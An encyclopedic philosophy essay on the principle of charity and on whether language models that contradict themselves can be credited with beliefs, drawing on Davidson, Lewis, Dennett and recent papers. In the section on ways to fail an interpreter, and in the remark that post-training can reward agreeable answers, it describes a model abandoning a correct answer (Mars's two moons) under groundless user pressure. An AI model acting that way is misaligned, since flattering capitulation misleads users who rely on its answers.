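# The principle of charity and inconsistent language models: whether to attribute fewer beliefs, fragmented beliefs or none

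## Radical interpretation and the principle of charity

In philosophy of language and mind, the principle of charity is the rule that anyone who wants to work out what a subject believes must presume that the subject reasons mostly well and is right about most things. This is stronger than the everyday rule of taking an opponent's words in their most reasonable sense before criticising them. N. L. Wilson introduced the principle in 1959 as a rule for deciding what a name refers to. W. V. Quine applied it to translating unknown languages, and in the 1970s Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett each made a version of it part of an account of what belief is.

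Their shared view is called interpretationism. It holds that a subject has a belief if the best interpretation of its behaviour and circumstances attributes that belief to it. On this view, having beliefs consists in being open to such an interpretation. Beliefs therefore differ from something like a bone fracture, which is there whether or not anyone could detect it.

This view doesn't require a believer to have a brain, so it applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as readily as to people. These programs answer questions, explain their answers and carry out tasks, and users often predict them quite well by assuming they believe what they output. But they also contradict themselves when a user rewords a question, state falsehoods fluently, and drop correct answers when a user objects. If a person did this often enough, an interpreter would be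 unsure what, if anything, they believed. The seriousness of this problem depends on what charity demands and why, and the three philosophers disagree about both.

### Belief and meaning as two unknowns

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what a subject believes, wants and means from its behaviour and circumstances, without knowing any of these in advance. A sincere utterance depends both on what the speaker means by the words and on what the speaker believes. The interpreter could infer the belief from the meaning, or guess the meaning from the belief, but starts out knowing neither. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, calls a speaker's holding a sentence true "the vector of two forces", meaning and belief, and the interpreter has to work out both from it.

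His example involves ketches and yawls, sailing boats with a tall main mast and a shorter mast towards the stern, which stands further back on a yawl. A ketch sails by, and your companion admires the handsome "yawl". Your companion may be using the word in its standard sense and falsely believe that the boat is a yawl. Or they may use "yawl" in a nonstandard sense that covers boats rigged like this one, and have a true belief about the boat. The remark alone is compatible with both readings, because a different assumption about what the word means can be offset by a different assumption about what your companion believes.

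The choice between the two interpretations depends on a presumption about how often people in the companion's position get such things wrong. If the companion has good eyesight and a clear view, Davidson finds the odd use of the word more plausible, since a mistake about a mast in plain sight would need explaining. In fog, or with the boat end-on, the same presumption would leave room for the false belief. Charity is therefore a default that a good explanation of the error can override. Later remarks might also change the interpretation. A companion who goes on to call every ketch in the harbour a yawl probably uses the word oddly, while one who mutters "oh, a ketch" when the boat turns probably made a mistake. But these remarks need interpreting too, so they can only be evidence about the companion's meanings and beliefs taken together.

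Davidson wants this method to work even when the interpreter and the speakers share no language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* sets out the steps using "Gavagai", a word Quine invented. A speaker of an unknown language holds "Gavagai!" true on Saturday at noon, while a rabbit is in view. After enough occasions like this, the interpreter generalises that these speakers hold "Gavagai!" true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit. The interpreter then concludes that "Gavagai!" *is* true, as they use it, when and only when they can see a rabbit. This step from "hold true" to "is true" relies on charity, because it assumes that the speakers are right about the animal in front of them. Without that assumption, the sentence could equally mean that a hare is running by, and the speakers could always be wrong about hares.

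### Davidson: no beliefs without agreement

Davidson therefore has the interpreter start by presuming general agreement. The interpreter assigns each sentence truth conditions that, in the interpreter's own opinion, are met when the speaker holds the sentence true. The policy allows exceptions for simplicity, for hunches about social conditioning, and for errors that common sense or science can explain. It still allows plenty of disagreement. Two people can differ about whether something is a yawl only if they agree about boats, masts and water, and Davidson thinks the purpose of charity is to make such disagreements possible.

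Davidson calls charity "not an option, but a condition of having a workable theory". He thinks an interpreter cannot drop it or later discover that it misled, as an investigator usually can with a method's presumptions, because until the interpreter has matched the speaker's sentences with sentences the interpreter holds true, there are no attributed beliefs to be wrong about. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), he argues that if an interpreter cannot find in a creature's behaviour a set of beliefs "largely consistent and true by our own standards", there are no grounds for treating it as a thinker or a speaker (quoted in Jackman's *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, 2003). Davidson therefore leaves no room for a creature that has beliefs no interpreter could ever identify, though most views of the mind allow that such a creature might exist.

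Davidson (1975), in *Thought and Talk*, ties belief to speech even more tightly. He discusses Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a squirrel through a wood and barks at the foot of the wrong tree. Davidson resists crediting the dog with the belief that the squirrel is up that tree, easy as it is to do so. He argues that to believe something, a creature must grasp that it could be mistaken. It learns the contrast between what someone holds true and what is true by interpreting others, where the contrast is used much as it was in the yawl example. He concludes that only a creature that interprets someone else's speech can have thoughts. The subtitle of Malpas's *Davidson's Holism* borrows from the essay's description of interpretation as "epistemology seen in the mirror of meaning". The standards by which a person ought to form beliefs are also the standards by which an interpreter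 ought to attribute them.

Davidson argues from constraints on a successful interpreter to the claim that belief itself is subject to norms of coherence and rationality. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* raises doubts about how much this kind of argument can establish. A codebreaker also has to assume things, such as that the message is in a known language, but one who finds no reading does not conclude that there was no message. The comparison fails at one point, in Davidson's favor, because a coded message has an author who already meant something by it, while in radical interpretation there is no prior meaning for the interpreter to miss. Someone who thinks that brain states carry content by themselves will reject this reply, which is roughly where interpretationists and their opponents disagree.

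### Lewis: charity as part of the definition of belief

Lewis (1974) reaches a similar position in *Radical Interpretation* but relies less on speech. He imagines a man called Karl and an interpreter who knows every physical fact about him, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what his parts are made of, his whole history, and what depends causally on what. From these facts, which Lewis labels P, the interpreter must work out Karl's beliefs and desires, both as the interpreter would express them and as Karl would, along with the meanings of Karl's sentences. Lewis uses the all-knowing interpreter to dramatise the question of how the physical facts settle the mental ones, and he is clear that he is not describing a practical procedure.

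Six principles constrain the solution:

- *Charity*: Karl believes what he ought to believe and desires what he ought to desire.
- *Rationalization*: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what his body does.
- *Truthfulness*: he takes part in a convention of truthfulness, which means roughly that he wants to utter a sentence only when it is true and expects the same of others.
- *Generativity*: a finite and fairly simple set of rules yields the meanings of his sentences.
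- *Manifestation*: his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has some reason for deceit or secrecy.
- *Triangle*: his attitudes come out the same in his language and in the interpreter's.

Lewis hopes to spell out Rationalization with decision theory. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. In a standard formulation, if $C(s \mid a)$ is Karl's credence that the world is in state $s$ given that he does $a$, and $U(s,a)$ is how much he would like that result, then what Karl does should be the option with the highest value of

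$$\sum_s C(s \mid a)\, U(s,a).$$

Lewis adds that Karl's beliefs and desires must be coherent enough for the comparison between options to make sense, a precondition that matters a good deal for erratic subjects.

As for Charity, a crude version would give Karl the interpreter's own beliefs. Lewis thinks it more charitable to allow for a life that has led Karl understandably into error. An interpreter should not attribute beliefs that Karl has had no reason to form, and should attribute the mistakes that the interpreter would have made with Karl's evidence and training. Lewis puts the improved version as the existence of a shared inductive method $I$, a way of getting from evidence to beliefs, such that

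$$I(\text{our evidence}) \approx \text{our beliefs} \quad\text{and}\quad I(\text{Karl's evidence}) \approx \text{Karl's beliefs}.$$

The "approximately" covers the effects of training on the method. Karl may never have learned to beware of hasty generalisation.

Lewis objects that a method like Davidson's puts too much weight on language as the vehicle of belief and too little on what people do apart from talking. He prefers to work out the beliefs and desires of Karl, the person being interpreted, from all his behaviour, including speech, and then work out what his words mean. The two methods have nearly the same evidence about a chatbot that only converses, but their evidence differs more once a model can also book a ticket or delete a file.

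Lewis regards these principles as more than a method, because he thinks they define "belief", "desire" and "meaning". He treats these words as terms of a common-sense theory of persons, and something counts as a person's system of beliefs only if it more or less conforms to that theory. It is a separate, empirical claim that nearly all humans have such a system, so Karl might turn out to have no beliefs at all. The phrase "more or less" makes this version less strict than Davidson's slogans. Lewis expects cases in which nothing satisfies every constraint and several compromises do about equally well, and he offers the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example.

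In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) adds that Karl's beliefs are those assigned to him by the best scheme of interpretation for his *kind*, even if that scheme fits Karl himself badly. Lewis compares a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In a normal unit, a certain hardware state amounts to having a particular number in register 17. A faulty unit in the same state also has that number in register 17, although the state no longer plays its usual role there. Lewis also considers cases where several schemes do equally well but conflict. One may then credit Karl only with the attitudes on which they agree or, "more daringly", with every attitude that any of them assigns. For an inconsistent subject, the first policy gives a small set of beliefs, and the second may well give a contradictory set.

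### Dennett: the beliefs a system ought to have

Dennett's version does not require translation. A person playing against a chess computer can best predict its next move by supposing that it wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and will choose a good move. Working out the move from its circuits or program would take too long. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. He advises attributing to a system the beliefs it ought to have, given its needs, senses and history, then the desires it ought to have, and predicting that it will do whatever is rational in light of both. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation of how the system acquired it.

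Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, oppose strong forms of this advice. They quote Dennett's gloss on rationality as "optimal design relative to a goal". They also report that Dennett insists on logic because someone who knows only one of a system's beliefs cannot predict what the system will do next unless it reliably infers what follows from that belief.

On Dennett's account, a believer is a system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and over a wide range. The presumption of rationality is therefore part of what belief is, since the strategy yields no predictions without it. This makes his version of charity the most open to counting machines as believers, and the easiest to test. If attributing a belief to a model based on one answer does not help predict its next answer, the attribution serves no purpose.

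### Coherence, truth and humanity

All of these versions combine two presumptions that can fail separately. The *coherence presumption* is that a subject's beliefs mostly fit one another and its actions. The *truth presumption* is that most of the subject's beliefs are true. Davidson calls these the Principle of Coherence and the Principle of Correspondence, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A conspiracy theorist with an answer for everything may have beliefs that fit together but are largely false. A well-read person may have mostly true beliefs but never notice that two of their opinions clash.

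Jackman blames Davidson for blurring the distinction. Under Wilson's original rule, a name refers to whichever individual makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true, and the speaker doesn't have to be logical for the rule to apply. Jackman extends the rule to the speaker's whole language and weights commitments instead of counting them. One commitment outweighs another if the speaker, on learning that one of the two is false, would keep the first and give up the second. But a speaker might give up A to keep B, B to keep C, and C to keep A, which would leave the weights partly indeterminate.

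Jackman also points out that the truth presumption helps to work out what the sentences a subject holds true mean, while the rationality presumption also helps with the earlier task of identifying those sentences. This earlier task is mostly easy with people, because a sincere assertion is enough to show which sentence the speaker holds true. It may be harder than working out meanings when a program outputs a sentence in one conversation and its negation in the next.

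The argument for coherence is that content depends on inference. Jackman quotes Quine's example of a speaker who assents to a compound sentence but not to one of its parts, which gives a translator a reason not to read the connecting word as "and". If someone ignores enough of the inferences that go with a word, nothing is left to give it that word's usual meaning. The argument for truth is that what beliefs are about depends on the believer's surroundings, and Davidson concludes from this that no one could be wrong about nearly everything.

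Richard Grandy, in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973), thought that interpreters should not try to maximise the truth of what speakers say and believe. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man Paul can see is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man at the party who really has a martini is a philosopher, but he is in the garden, where Paul cannot see him. An interpreter trying to make Paul's statement true would take him to be talking about the man in the garden. Anyone else would say that Paul has a false but easily understood belief about the man in front of him.

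Under Grandy's *principle of humanity*, the interpreter attributes the beliefs, including errors, that would be understandable in the subject's situation. A teaching page from Lander University describes this as maximising intelligibility instead of truth. Davidson goes partway towards this by allowing for explicable error, and Lewis's improved Charity is very nearly the same principle, so humanity and charity differ less than their names suggest. But humanity, unlike charity, requires the interpreter to be able to imagine being in the subject's situation. Imagining Paul's situation takes no effort, but it is much less clear what it would be like to be a language model that has read a large part of the internet and never seen a boat.

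### How much irrationality an interpreter may find

"Presume that the subject is rational" can mean anything from a mild caution to an absolute ban. Thagard and Nisbett, a philosopher and a psychologist, distinguish five levels of stringency:

1. Do not assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Give no special prior weight to the hypothesis that they are.
3. Call them irrational only with an empirically supported account of what they are doing when they break the rules.
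4. Call them irrational only if the evidence is overwhelming.
5. Never call them irrational.

Each level applies to translation, inference and choice, which makes fifteen principles of charity. In translation, charity discourages rendering someone's words as contradictory or absurd. In inference, it discourages concluding that someone has broken the rules of deductive or inductive reasoning, and in choice, that someone has broken the standards of good decision making. Thagard and Nisbett defend level 3 for all three activities and think that levels 4 and 5 make it harder to understand people.

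Thagard and Nisbett argue that an interpreter can learn what a speaker means by "not" and "and" from many ordinary uses. If the speaker then asserts an isolated contradiction, it makes little sense to revise a well-supported translation to remove it. Hegel, for example, wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. He used the ordinary German words and plainly meant to challenge the law of contradiction, so a translator who removed the contradiction would get him wrong. Quine had worried that a contradiction logically implies every sentence, so that someone who accepted one would have to accept everything. Thagard and Nisbett reply that logic tells people what they may infer but does not oblige them to infer it, and nobody believes all the consequences of what they believe.

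The evidence on inference comes from experiments. Psychologists asked people whether a hospital with about 15 births a day or one with about 45 would more often have an unusual proportion of boys. Subjects saw no difference, although small samples vary more than large ones. In another study, subjects predicted extremely high grades for a student with a very good sense of humour, just as they did for one with very high intelligence test scores, even though they did not think humour was a good guide to grades. People who read about one squalid welfare case thought worse of welfare recipients in general, whether the researchers had described the case as typical or highly unusual.

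These results count heavily against levels 4 and 5 but much less against Davidson. Each mistake stands out because so much else went right: the subjects understood the question, knew what a hospital is, and could compare 15 with 45. Charity permits local failures like these, and none of the experiments found a subject who failed everywhere. Thagard and Nisbett quote Stephen Stich's suggestion that we can describe a subject in terms of beliefs only if we can imagine making the subject's errors ourselves. This is a version of the principle of humanity, and it shifts the question from how many errors a subject makes to what kind they are. Level 3 also requires an account of what produces the errors, which for a language model means knowing a little about how it works.

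### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable quantities, called *weights*. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, so everyone using a given version uses the same weights.

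A user supplies some text, the *prompt*. The function takes the prompt and returns a probability for every token that could follow. Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called *sampling*, adds it to the text, and runs the function again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer $t_1, \dots, t_n$ to a prompt $c$ is therefore

$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid c, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

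If "Yes" has a probability of 0.7 as the first token and "No" has 0.3, about three in ten runs with the same weights and prompt will begin with "No". Software can instead pick the most likely token every time, which removes the variation between runs, but a small change in the prompt may still change which token is most likely.

In a conversation, the function receives the user's messages so far, the model's earlier answers, and any instructions from the company running the service. This text is the *context*, and it and the weights are the only information available to the model. Two conversations with the same model share only the weights, unless the service copies notes from one to the other. Some of the later arguments depend on exactly what the interpreter is interpreting, so this report uses *instance* to mean a model together with the text of one particular conversation.

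After its first training, a model will continue any kind of text in any voice. Developers then turn it into an assistant through *post-training*, which uses sample conversations and scores for the model's answers. The scores come from human raters, other models or automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code runs. Training on them makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Raters like accurate answers, but they can also like agreeable and confident ones. Post-training usually also gives the model a *persona*, a character with a stable manner and outlook that it can take on in many conversations.

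To an interpretationist, all of this is part of P, the physical facts from which the interpretation has to come. It doesn't settle whether a model has beliefs, just as a wiring diagram of Karl's brain wouldn't settle whether Karl does.

### Four ways to fail an interpreter

The examples here are invented, and simple on purpose.

A language model can contradict itself when a question is reworded. Suppose a user asks whether the Tagus is longer than the Ebro, and the model answers yes. In a new conversation, the user asks whether the Ebro is shorter than the Tagus, and the model answers no, although both questions have the same correct answer. This is an example of *prompt sensitivity*, a change in a model's answer caused by rewording or reformatting the same question.

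A model's statements and actions can conflict. Suppose a model tells a user that a museum is closed on Mondays, then buys tickets for Monday when the user asks it to arrange the visit. Whether we take the model to believe that the museum is open or closed on Mondays, we can explain only one of these two acts. In Lewis's terms, the belief that the museum is closed satisfies Manifestation, because the model states it, but violates Rationalization, because it gives the model no reason to buy the tickets.

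A model may abandon a correct answer under pressure. For example, a user asks how many moons Mars has, and the model correctly answers two. The user replies that this seems wrong but gives no reason, and the model apologises and says three. Changing one's mind can be rational, and another person's opinion is sometimes evidence, so an interpreter has to ask whether the objection carried any information, and in this case it carried hardly any.

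A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no support in its training data or context. For example, when a user asks about an obscure nineteenth-century bridge engineer, a model might give a date of birth, a prize and the title of a memoir that does not exist, all in the same tone it uses to state the boiling point of water.

The rivers, museum and moons examples challenge the presumption of coherence, while the memoir example challenges the presumption of truth. The memoir may contain no incoherence, since an invented life can be consistent.

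An interpreter might treat the rivers as Davidson treated the yawl, and suppose that the model means something unusual by "shorter". This seems unlikely to work, because the model uses "shorter" correctly across thousands of other sentences, and Thagard and Nisbett's point about well-supported translations fully applies. If the model means the usual thing by "shorter", the problem must be with the beliefs, or with the assumption that one subject produced both answers. The principle of humanity helps more with the moons than with the rivers. Most people have at some time backed down in front of someone insistent, so the moons are easy to understand. Answering yes about the Tagus and no about the Ebro, with no sign of haste or confusion, is closer to the kind of error that Stich thought would undermine talk of belief.

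An interpreter has four options when a subject answers well most of the time but fails in these ways. One is to attribute no beliefs, on the grounds that a subject this inconsistent does not meet the conditions for having any. A more moderate option is to attribute fewer beliefs than the answers suggest, keeping only those that hold up when the wording and the situation change. A third is to attribute conflicting beliefs to the model but divide them into fragments, each consistent and each guiding behaviour in some circumstances but not others, much as Davidson later divided the human mind to explain irrationality. The fourth is to assign the contradictory answers to different believers, such as separate instances or personas, so that none of them need be inconsistent.

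## The case that inconsistent models have no beliefs

An interpreter who keeps finding contradictions may conclude that the subject has no beliefs. Davidson and Lewis both allowed for this, and several philosophers now defend this conclusion about language models, although some of their arguments rely less on inconsistency than one might expect.

### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, combine two claims, which can go by the names of the evidence premise and the rationality premise:

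1. *Evidence premise*: if ChatGPT thinks, it does not respond correctly to its evidence, and so is not rational.
2. *Rationality premise*: thinkers are by nature rational, so if ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
3. Therefore, ChatGPT does not think.

Stoljar and Zhang argue that ChatGPT does not think, because if it did, it would be both rational and not rational, which is impossible. Their conclusion also covers belief, because they understand rationality in terms of inferences from one belief to another. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) set out the definition in *How LLMs Might Think*. A subject is rational if and only if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or confirm the belief it ends with. Someone who sees a wet street and concludes that it has rained makes a correct inference in this sense, even if a street cleaner has just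 driven past.

The support for the evidence premise is that training gives a language model information about which tokens tend to follow which. If this information amounts to beliefs, they are beliefs about words, whereas an answer about the Tagus would express a belief about a river. The fact that "yes" usually follows a certain string of words does not confirm that the Tagus is longer than the Ebro. Stoljar and Zhang argue that inferring one from the other confuses use and mention, like concluding that Paris is small because "Paris" has five letters. They concede that the model's conclusions might also be about words, in which case its inferences could be correct, but it would be thinking about tokens at best.

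This argument doesn't depend on contradictions, since a model that answered every question about rivers correctly and consistently would commit the same fallacy. The premise is also open to challenge, because most of what people know about the Ebro comes from sentences too. Someone who looks up its length in an atlas moves from a printed sentence to a fact about a river, and this is a good way to learn about rivers. A defender of the premise could reply that the reader already knows what rivers are and that the people who make atlases measure them. But much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether a model has anything comparable.

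To support the rationality premise, Stoljar and Zhang imagine a subject that never responds correctly to its evidence. They think it is better to suppose that this subject is not a thinker than that it is an extremely irrational one. They claim that the premise holds by and large, not that it is a necessary truth, so it is compatible with the mistakes about hospitals and grades that psychologists have found in people.

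The two premises may use "rational" in different senses. By the definition, a subject stops being rational once most of its inferences are wrong. The imagined subject supports only a much weaker requirement, that a thinker must get at least something right. Someone who reasons correctly four times in ten would fail the definition but would look nothing like the imagined subject. The argument can use the weak sense throughout, but then the evidence premise must claim that ChatGPT never makes a correct inference. The point about use and mention would establish this, if it is sound, because it applies to every step from text to world. Contradictions would not, since a model that contradicts itself about rivers may still do a lot of arithmetic correctly. An argument from inconsistency therefore needs the stronger sense, on which thinkers are *mostly* rational, and the imagined subject does not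 support that.

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the rationality premise in either sense. They argue that a bad inference is still an inference, and that making inferences is a form of thinking, so an irrational subject still thinks. They argue that this holds on quite different theories of inference. If inference requires taking one's premises to support one's conclusion, people can do that mistakenly. If it requires only a rule built into the mind, the rule could be a bad one, such as "if F then G; G; therefore F". If it is a kind of sorting by similarity, an animal can sort wrongly. Lions in one reserve have learnt that they can safely attack a giraffe whose legs have sunk into a sandy riverbed, and a lioness who attacks after misjudging the depth of the sand has made a bad inference.

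These examples show that a thinker can make bad inferences, which Stoljar and Zhang accept. It is less clear that a thinker could make *only* bad ones. The lioness, for instance, was right about a good deal, including what a giraffe is. Interpretationists have a reason to doubt that a thinker could always infer badly, because they hold that content depends on inference. If all of a subject's inferences failed, an interpreter would have no grounds for assigning the contents that make them failures. So the reply from bad inferences works well against someone who thinks of inference as a process in the head, whatever its results, but less well against Davidson.

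### Why next-word prediction gives incoherent odds

Anyone can make a model contradict itself. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein tries to prove that inconsistency follows from the way these systems produce answers and that no amount of further training would remove it.

For the proof, Goldstein generously assumes that the model's token probabilities are *semantically coherent*, which means that they depend on what a question means and not on how the user words it. For example, the probability of "yes" after "Is A true?" equals the probability of "no" after "Is A not true?". Such a model would not have the problem with the Tagus and the Ebro, but problems arise when software turns its probabilities into an answer.

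Suppose Ana and Bea are two of the runners in a race that cannot end in a tie. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether Ana will win, 0.4 when asked whether Bea will win, and therefore 0.8 when asked whether one of them will win. If the software always picks the most likely token, the model answers "no" to the first two questions and "yes" to the third. These answers cannot all be true. Some philosophers think people may reasonably answer this way when they are only giving their best guess, so Goldstein turns to questions about probability.

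A user now asks, in three separate conversations, how likely A is, how likely B is and how likely "A or B" is. The model divides its probability between three hypotheses about the odds:

| Hypothesis | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| P2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| P3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each hypothesis is coherent taken alone, because the last column is the sum of the two before it. The model's answers are not:

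1. For A, the answer "30%" has a probability of 0.4, while "10%" and "20%" have 0.3 each. The model answers 30%.
2. For B, "40%" wins in the same way.
3. For "A or B", P2 and P3 agree on 30%. Together they give that answer a probability of 0.6, which beats the 0.4 for "70%". The model answers 30%.
4. Since Ana and Bea cannot both win, the probability of "A or B" must be the sum of the other two, which is 70%. The model has answered 30%.

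A person who was unsure between the same hypotheses could average them instead of picking a winner each time. For A, the average is

$$0.4 \times 30\% + 0.3 \times 10\% + 0.3 \times 20\% = 21\%.$$

The same calculation gives 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which equals the 21% for A plus the 25% for B. Averages of coherent probabilities always add up in this way, but the most popular answers need not, because each can come from a different hypothesis.

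The same thing happens whenever the leading hypothesis has less than half the weight and the others disagree with each other about A and about B but agree on "A or B". Sampling makes the inconsistency worse, since the model may answer 30% in one run and 10% in the next.

Incoherent odds can cost money. Suppose someone pays 0.60 for a bet that returns 1.00 if *p* is true, and another 0.60 for a bet that returns 1.00 if *p* is false. Exactly one bet will pay, so the bettor spends 1.20, gets back 1.00, and loses 0.20 whatever happens. Each price looks fair to someone with a credence of 0.6 in both *p* and not-*p*, but those credences add up to more than 1. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that a bettor finds acceptable individually but that together guarantee a loss.

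Goldstein constructs a set of bets that guarantees the model a loss, using a prompt about a casino. The prompt asks for the price at which the model would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays 100 dollars. Given the weights in the table, the model buys a bet on A for 30 dollars, buys a bet on B for 40, and sells a bet on "A or B" for 30, so it has spent 40 dollars more than it has received. If Ana or Bea wins, it collects 100 dollars on one bet and pays out 100 on another. If neither wins, no bet pays. Either way, the model loses 40 dollars.

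The model's choices can be inconsistent in much the same way. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.4 to the preference order ABC and 0.2 to each of BCA, CAB and CBA. When a user offers the options in pairs, the model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a probability of 0.6. Someone could keep offering it swaps around this cycle, charging a small fee for each, until it ran out of money.

The "never" in Goldstein's title depends on the model remaining uncertain between several answers about the odds. A model that put nearly all its probability on 21%, 25% and 46% would lose nothing. Goldstein thinks training prevents this, because a system that predicts text does best by matching the variety of what people write, and because developers penalise extreme predictions during training. That is a good reason to expect a spread of answers from a model that has only learnt to predict text,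 but it is less persuasive for one that has gone through post-training, which rewards good answers and where a developer could score forecasts on their accuracy. Goldstein also grants that the barrier disappears within a single conversation, where the model can use its earlier answers of 30% and 40% to reply with 70%. So the proof applies to a set of weights that different people question separately, which is how most people use language models.

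### Falling short of the ideal

People aren't ideally rational either, and some researchers have argued that human preferences are also circular. Incoherence rules out belief only on the strictest form of interpretationism, according to which a subject has beliefs and desires only if its choices satisfy every axiom of decision theory. Goldstein considers this too strong and finds it more plausible that a subject's credences and desires are the most natural ones that roughly fit its choices. On that view, a subject can have beliefs despite an occasional lapse.

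Goldstein's case against models therefore depends on what kind of lapse they have. Consider an organism that makes the choice it considers best 95% of the time and chooses at random the other 5%. The best theory of its behaviour attributes beliefs and desires to it, plus some noise. The best theory of a person is similar, but replaces the noise with a list of biases, each of which takes effect in recognisable circumstances. Goldstein thinks that a next-word predictor fits neither description. Its failures come from the same process as its successes, and they can occur whenever it spreads its probability over several answers, which is nearly all the time. One can explain all its output by its token probabilities, without mentioning beliefs.

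An interpretationist should hesitate before accepting that last step. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, observe that a mechanical explanation excludes a mental one only if the two compete. An account of what someone's neurons did does not usually compete with the explanation that they wanted a coffee. They also object that "it predicts the next token" fits any output, and so gives no idea which output to expect. Using token probabilities to find out how a model will answer a question about the Tagus requires running the model. Someone who assumes that the model believes the Tagus is longer can predict many of its answers without running it, and by Dennett's standard that is a good reason to attribute the belief. Goldstein could reply that the prediction will fail once the user rewords the question. The dispute then depends on how often it fails, which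 researchers can measure.

One might also look for the model's beliefs in its token probabilities instead of its answers. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a formula for doing so. After the question "Is it the case that *p*?", let $as(p)$ be the total probability of all the ways of assenting, such as "yes" and "sure", and let $ds(p)$ be the total probability of all the ways of dissenting. The model's credence in *p* is then

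$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}.$$

The division leaves out refusals and changes of subject. On this definition, the model in the race example has credences of 0.4 in A, 0.4 in B and 0.8 in "A or B". Those credences are coherent, even though the answers the software picks contradict one another.

Goldstein objects that these numbers don't play the role of beliefs, which guide action together with desires. Someone with a credence of 0.4 in rain will take an umbrella if they hate getting wet, whereas a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 tends to answer "no" regardless of the stakes. Goldstein admits that a large network might contain something like credences and desires that jointly shape its token probabilities, so this objection is not decisive. The remaining argument against belief is that the outputs are incoherent, which again raises the question of how incoherent a believer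 can be.

### A library instead of a believer

Anyone who denies that models have beliefs needs another explanation of why their answers are so often good. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald develop one they call *bibliotechnism*. It builds on a suggestion by the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues that language models are a cultural technology, like the printing press. According to bibliotechnism, a model passes on what people have already written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions of its own.

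If models are like libraries, we should expect them to contain contradictions. A library may have one book that puts a battle in the spring and another that puts it in the autumn, but nobody would attribute either belief to the library. A model trained on both books might output either date, depending on which book's wording the question resembled.

Lederman and Mahowald are mainly concerned with meaning. The words on a photocopy mean something because the author of the original meant something by them. Models, however, produce sentences that nobody has written before. To show that such sentences can still derive their meaning from human writing, they imagine a program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names. Given a sentence about Shakespeare's birth, it might output "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is new and false, but it still makes sense because the program takes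 its words from people and keeps the form of the sentence they wrote. Language models do something similar on a much larger scale. They reliably turn intelligible training text into intelligible output, which need not be true. Bibliotechnism can therefore accommodate falsehoods as easily as contradictions.

It has more trouble with new names. When Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to invent a name for a historical figure of its choice, it described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him before, so the model could not have copied the reference from its training text.

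A defender of bibliotechnism has to find a person whose intentions give the name its reference. The user is one candidate, but the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre if a random process had generated the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald think the reader is a more promising candidate. However, readers can learn from things that have no linguistic meaning. If a species of frog evolved to make a noise like "rain" on nights before wet weather, people could use the croak as a forecast, but the croak would not refer to rain. If the model itself intended the name to refer to Robespierre, there would be no need to find a person who did.

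Interpretationists can accept that solution if attributing beliefs and intentions explains the model's behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald take this to mean that the resulting predictions are accurate enough, cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to derive. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, fails this test because treating it as a table of stock replies predicts its blunders better. Lederman and Mahowald think some interpretationists will judge that current models pass. The library comparison works best for conflicting answers in different conversations and worst when a model coins a name and then uses it correctly for a whole paragraph, because libraries don't keep track of what has just been said.

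Another argument for withholding the word "believes" applies specifically to a bare model, meaning the function from text to token probabilities with nothing attached to it. People learn to talk by living among other speakers in a shared world, and they assume this background when they say that someone believes something. A believer can check the world, discover that it was wrong and change its mind, whereas a bare model has only a record of how people put words together. When a user asks which river is longer, the model returns the words that would probably come next in text of that sort, whether or not they are true. On this view, saying that it "believes" the Tagus is longer is a convenient shorthand, like saying that a phone thinks it is in Madrid.

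This case gets weaker as developers connect the bare model to more tools, such as a camera, a search tool or a ticket-buying tool that reports whether the purchase went through. The extended system can check its statements against something other than its training text. Davidson might still ask whether the extended system interprets other speakers, which he thought all believers do.

### Breaking a norm and not being subject to one

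Hofweber and colleagues call a toaster *arational* rather than irrational, because the norms of rationality do not apply to it. A person is irrational if they believe both that Paris is in France and that it is not, because they violate norms that do apply to them. A model that contradicts itself could be either irrational or arational.

On one view, whether a language model has beliefs depends on how it was made. A belief, unlike other ways of representing the world, is defective simply by being false. Imagining that one is the head chef of a French restaurant is not defective just because one isn't. The internal states of a model that has only learnt to predict text are judged by whether they help to match the training data, so a false picture of the world would not be defective if it predicted the text better. The training text also contradicts itself, so a model that has learnt it accurately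 should contradict itself too. People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions, so a contradiction in their beliefs means that something has gone wrong.

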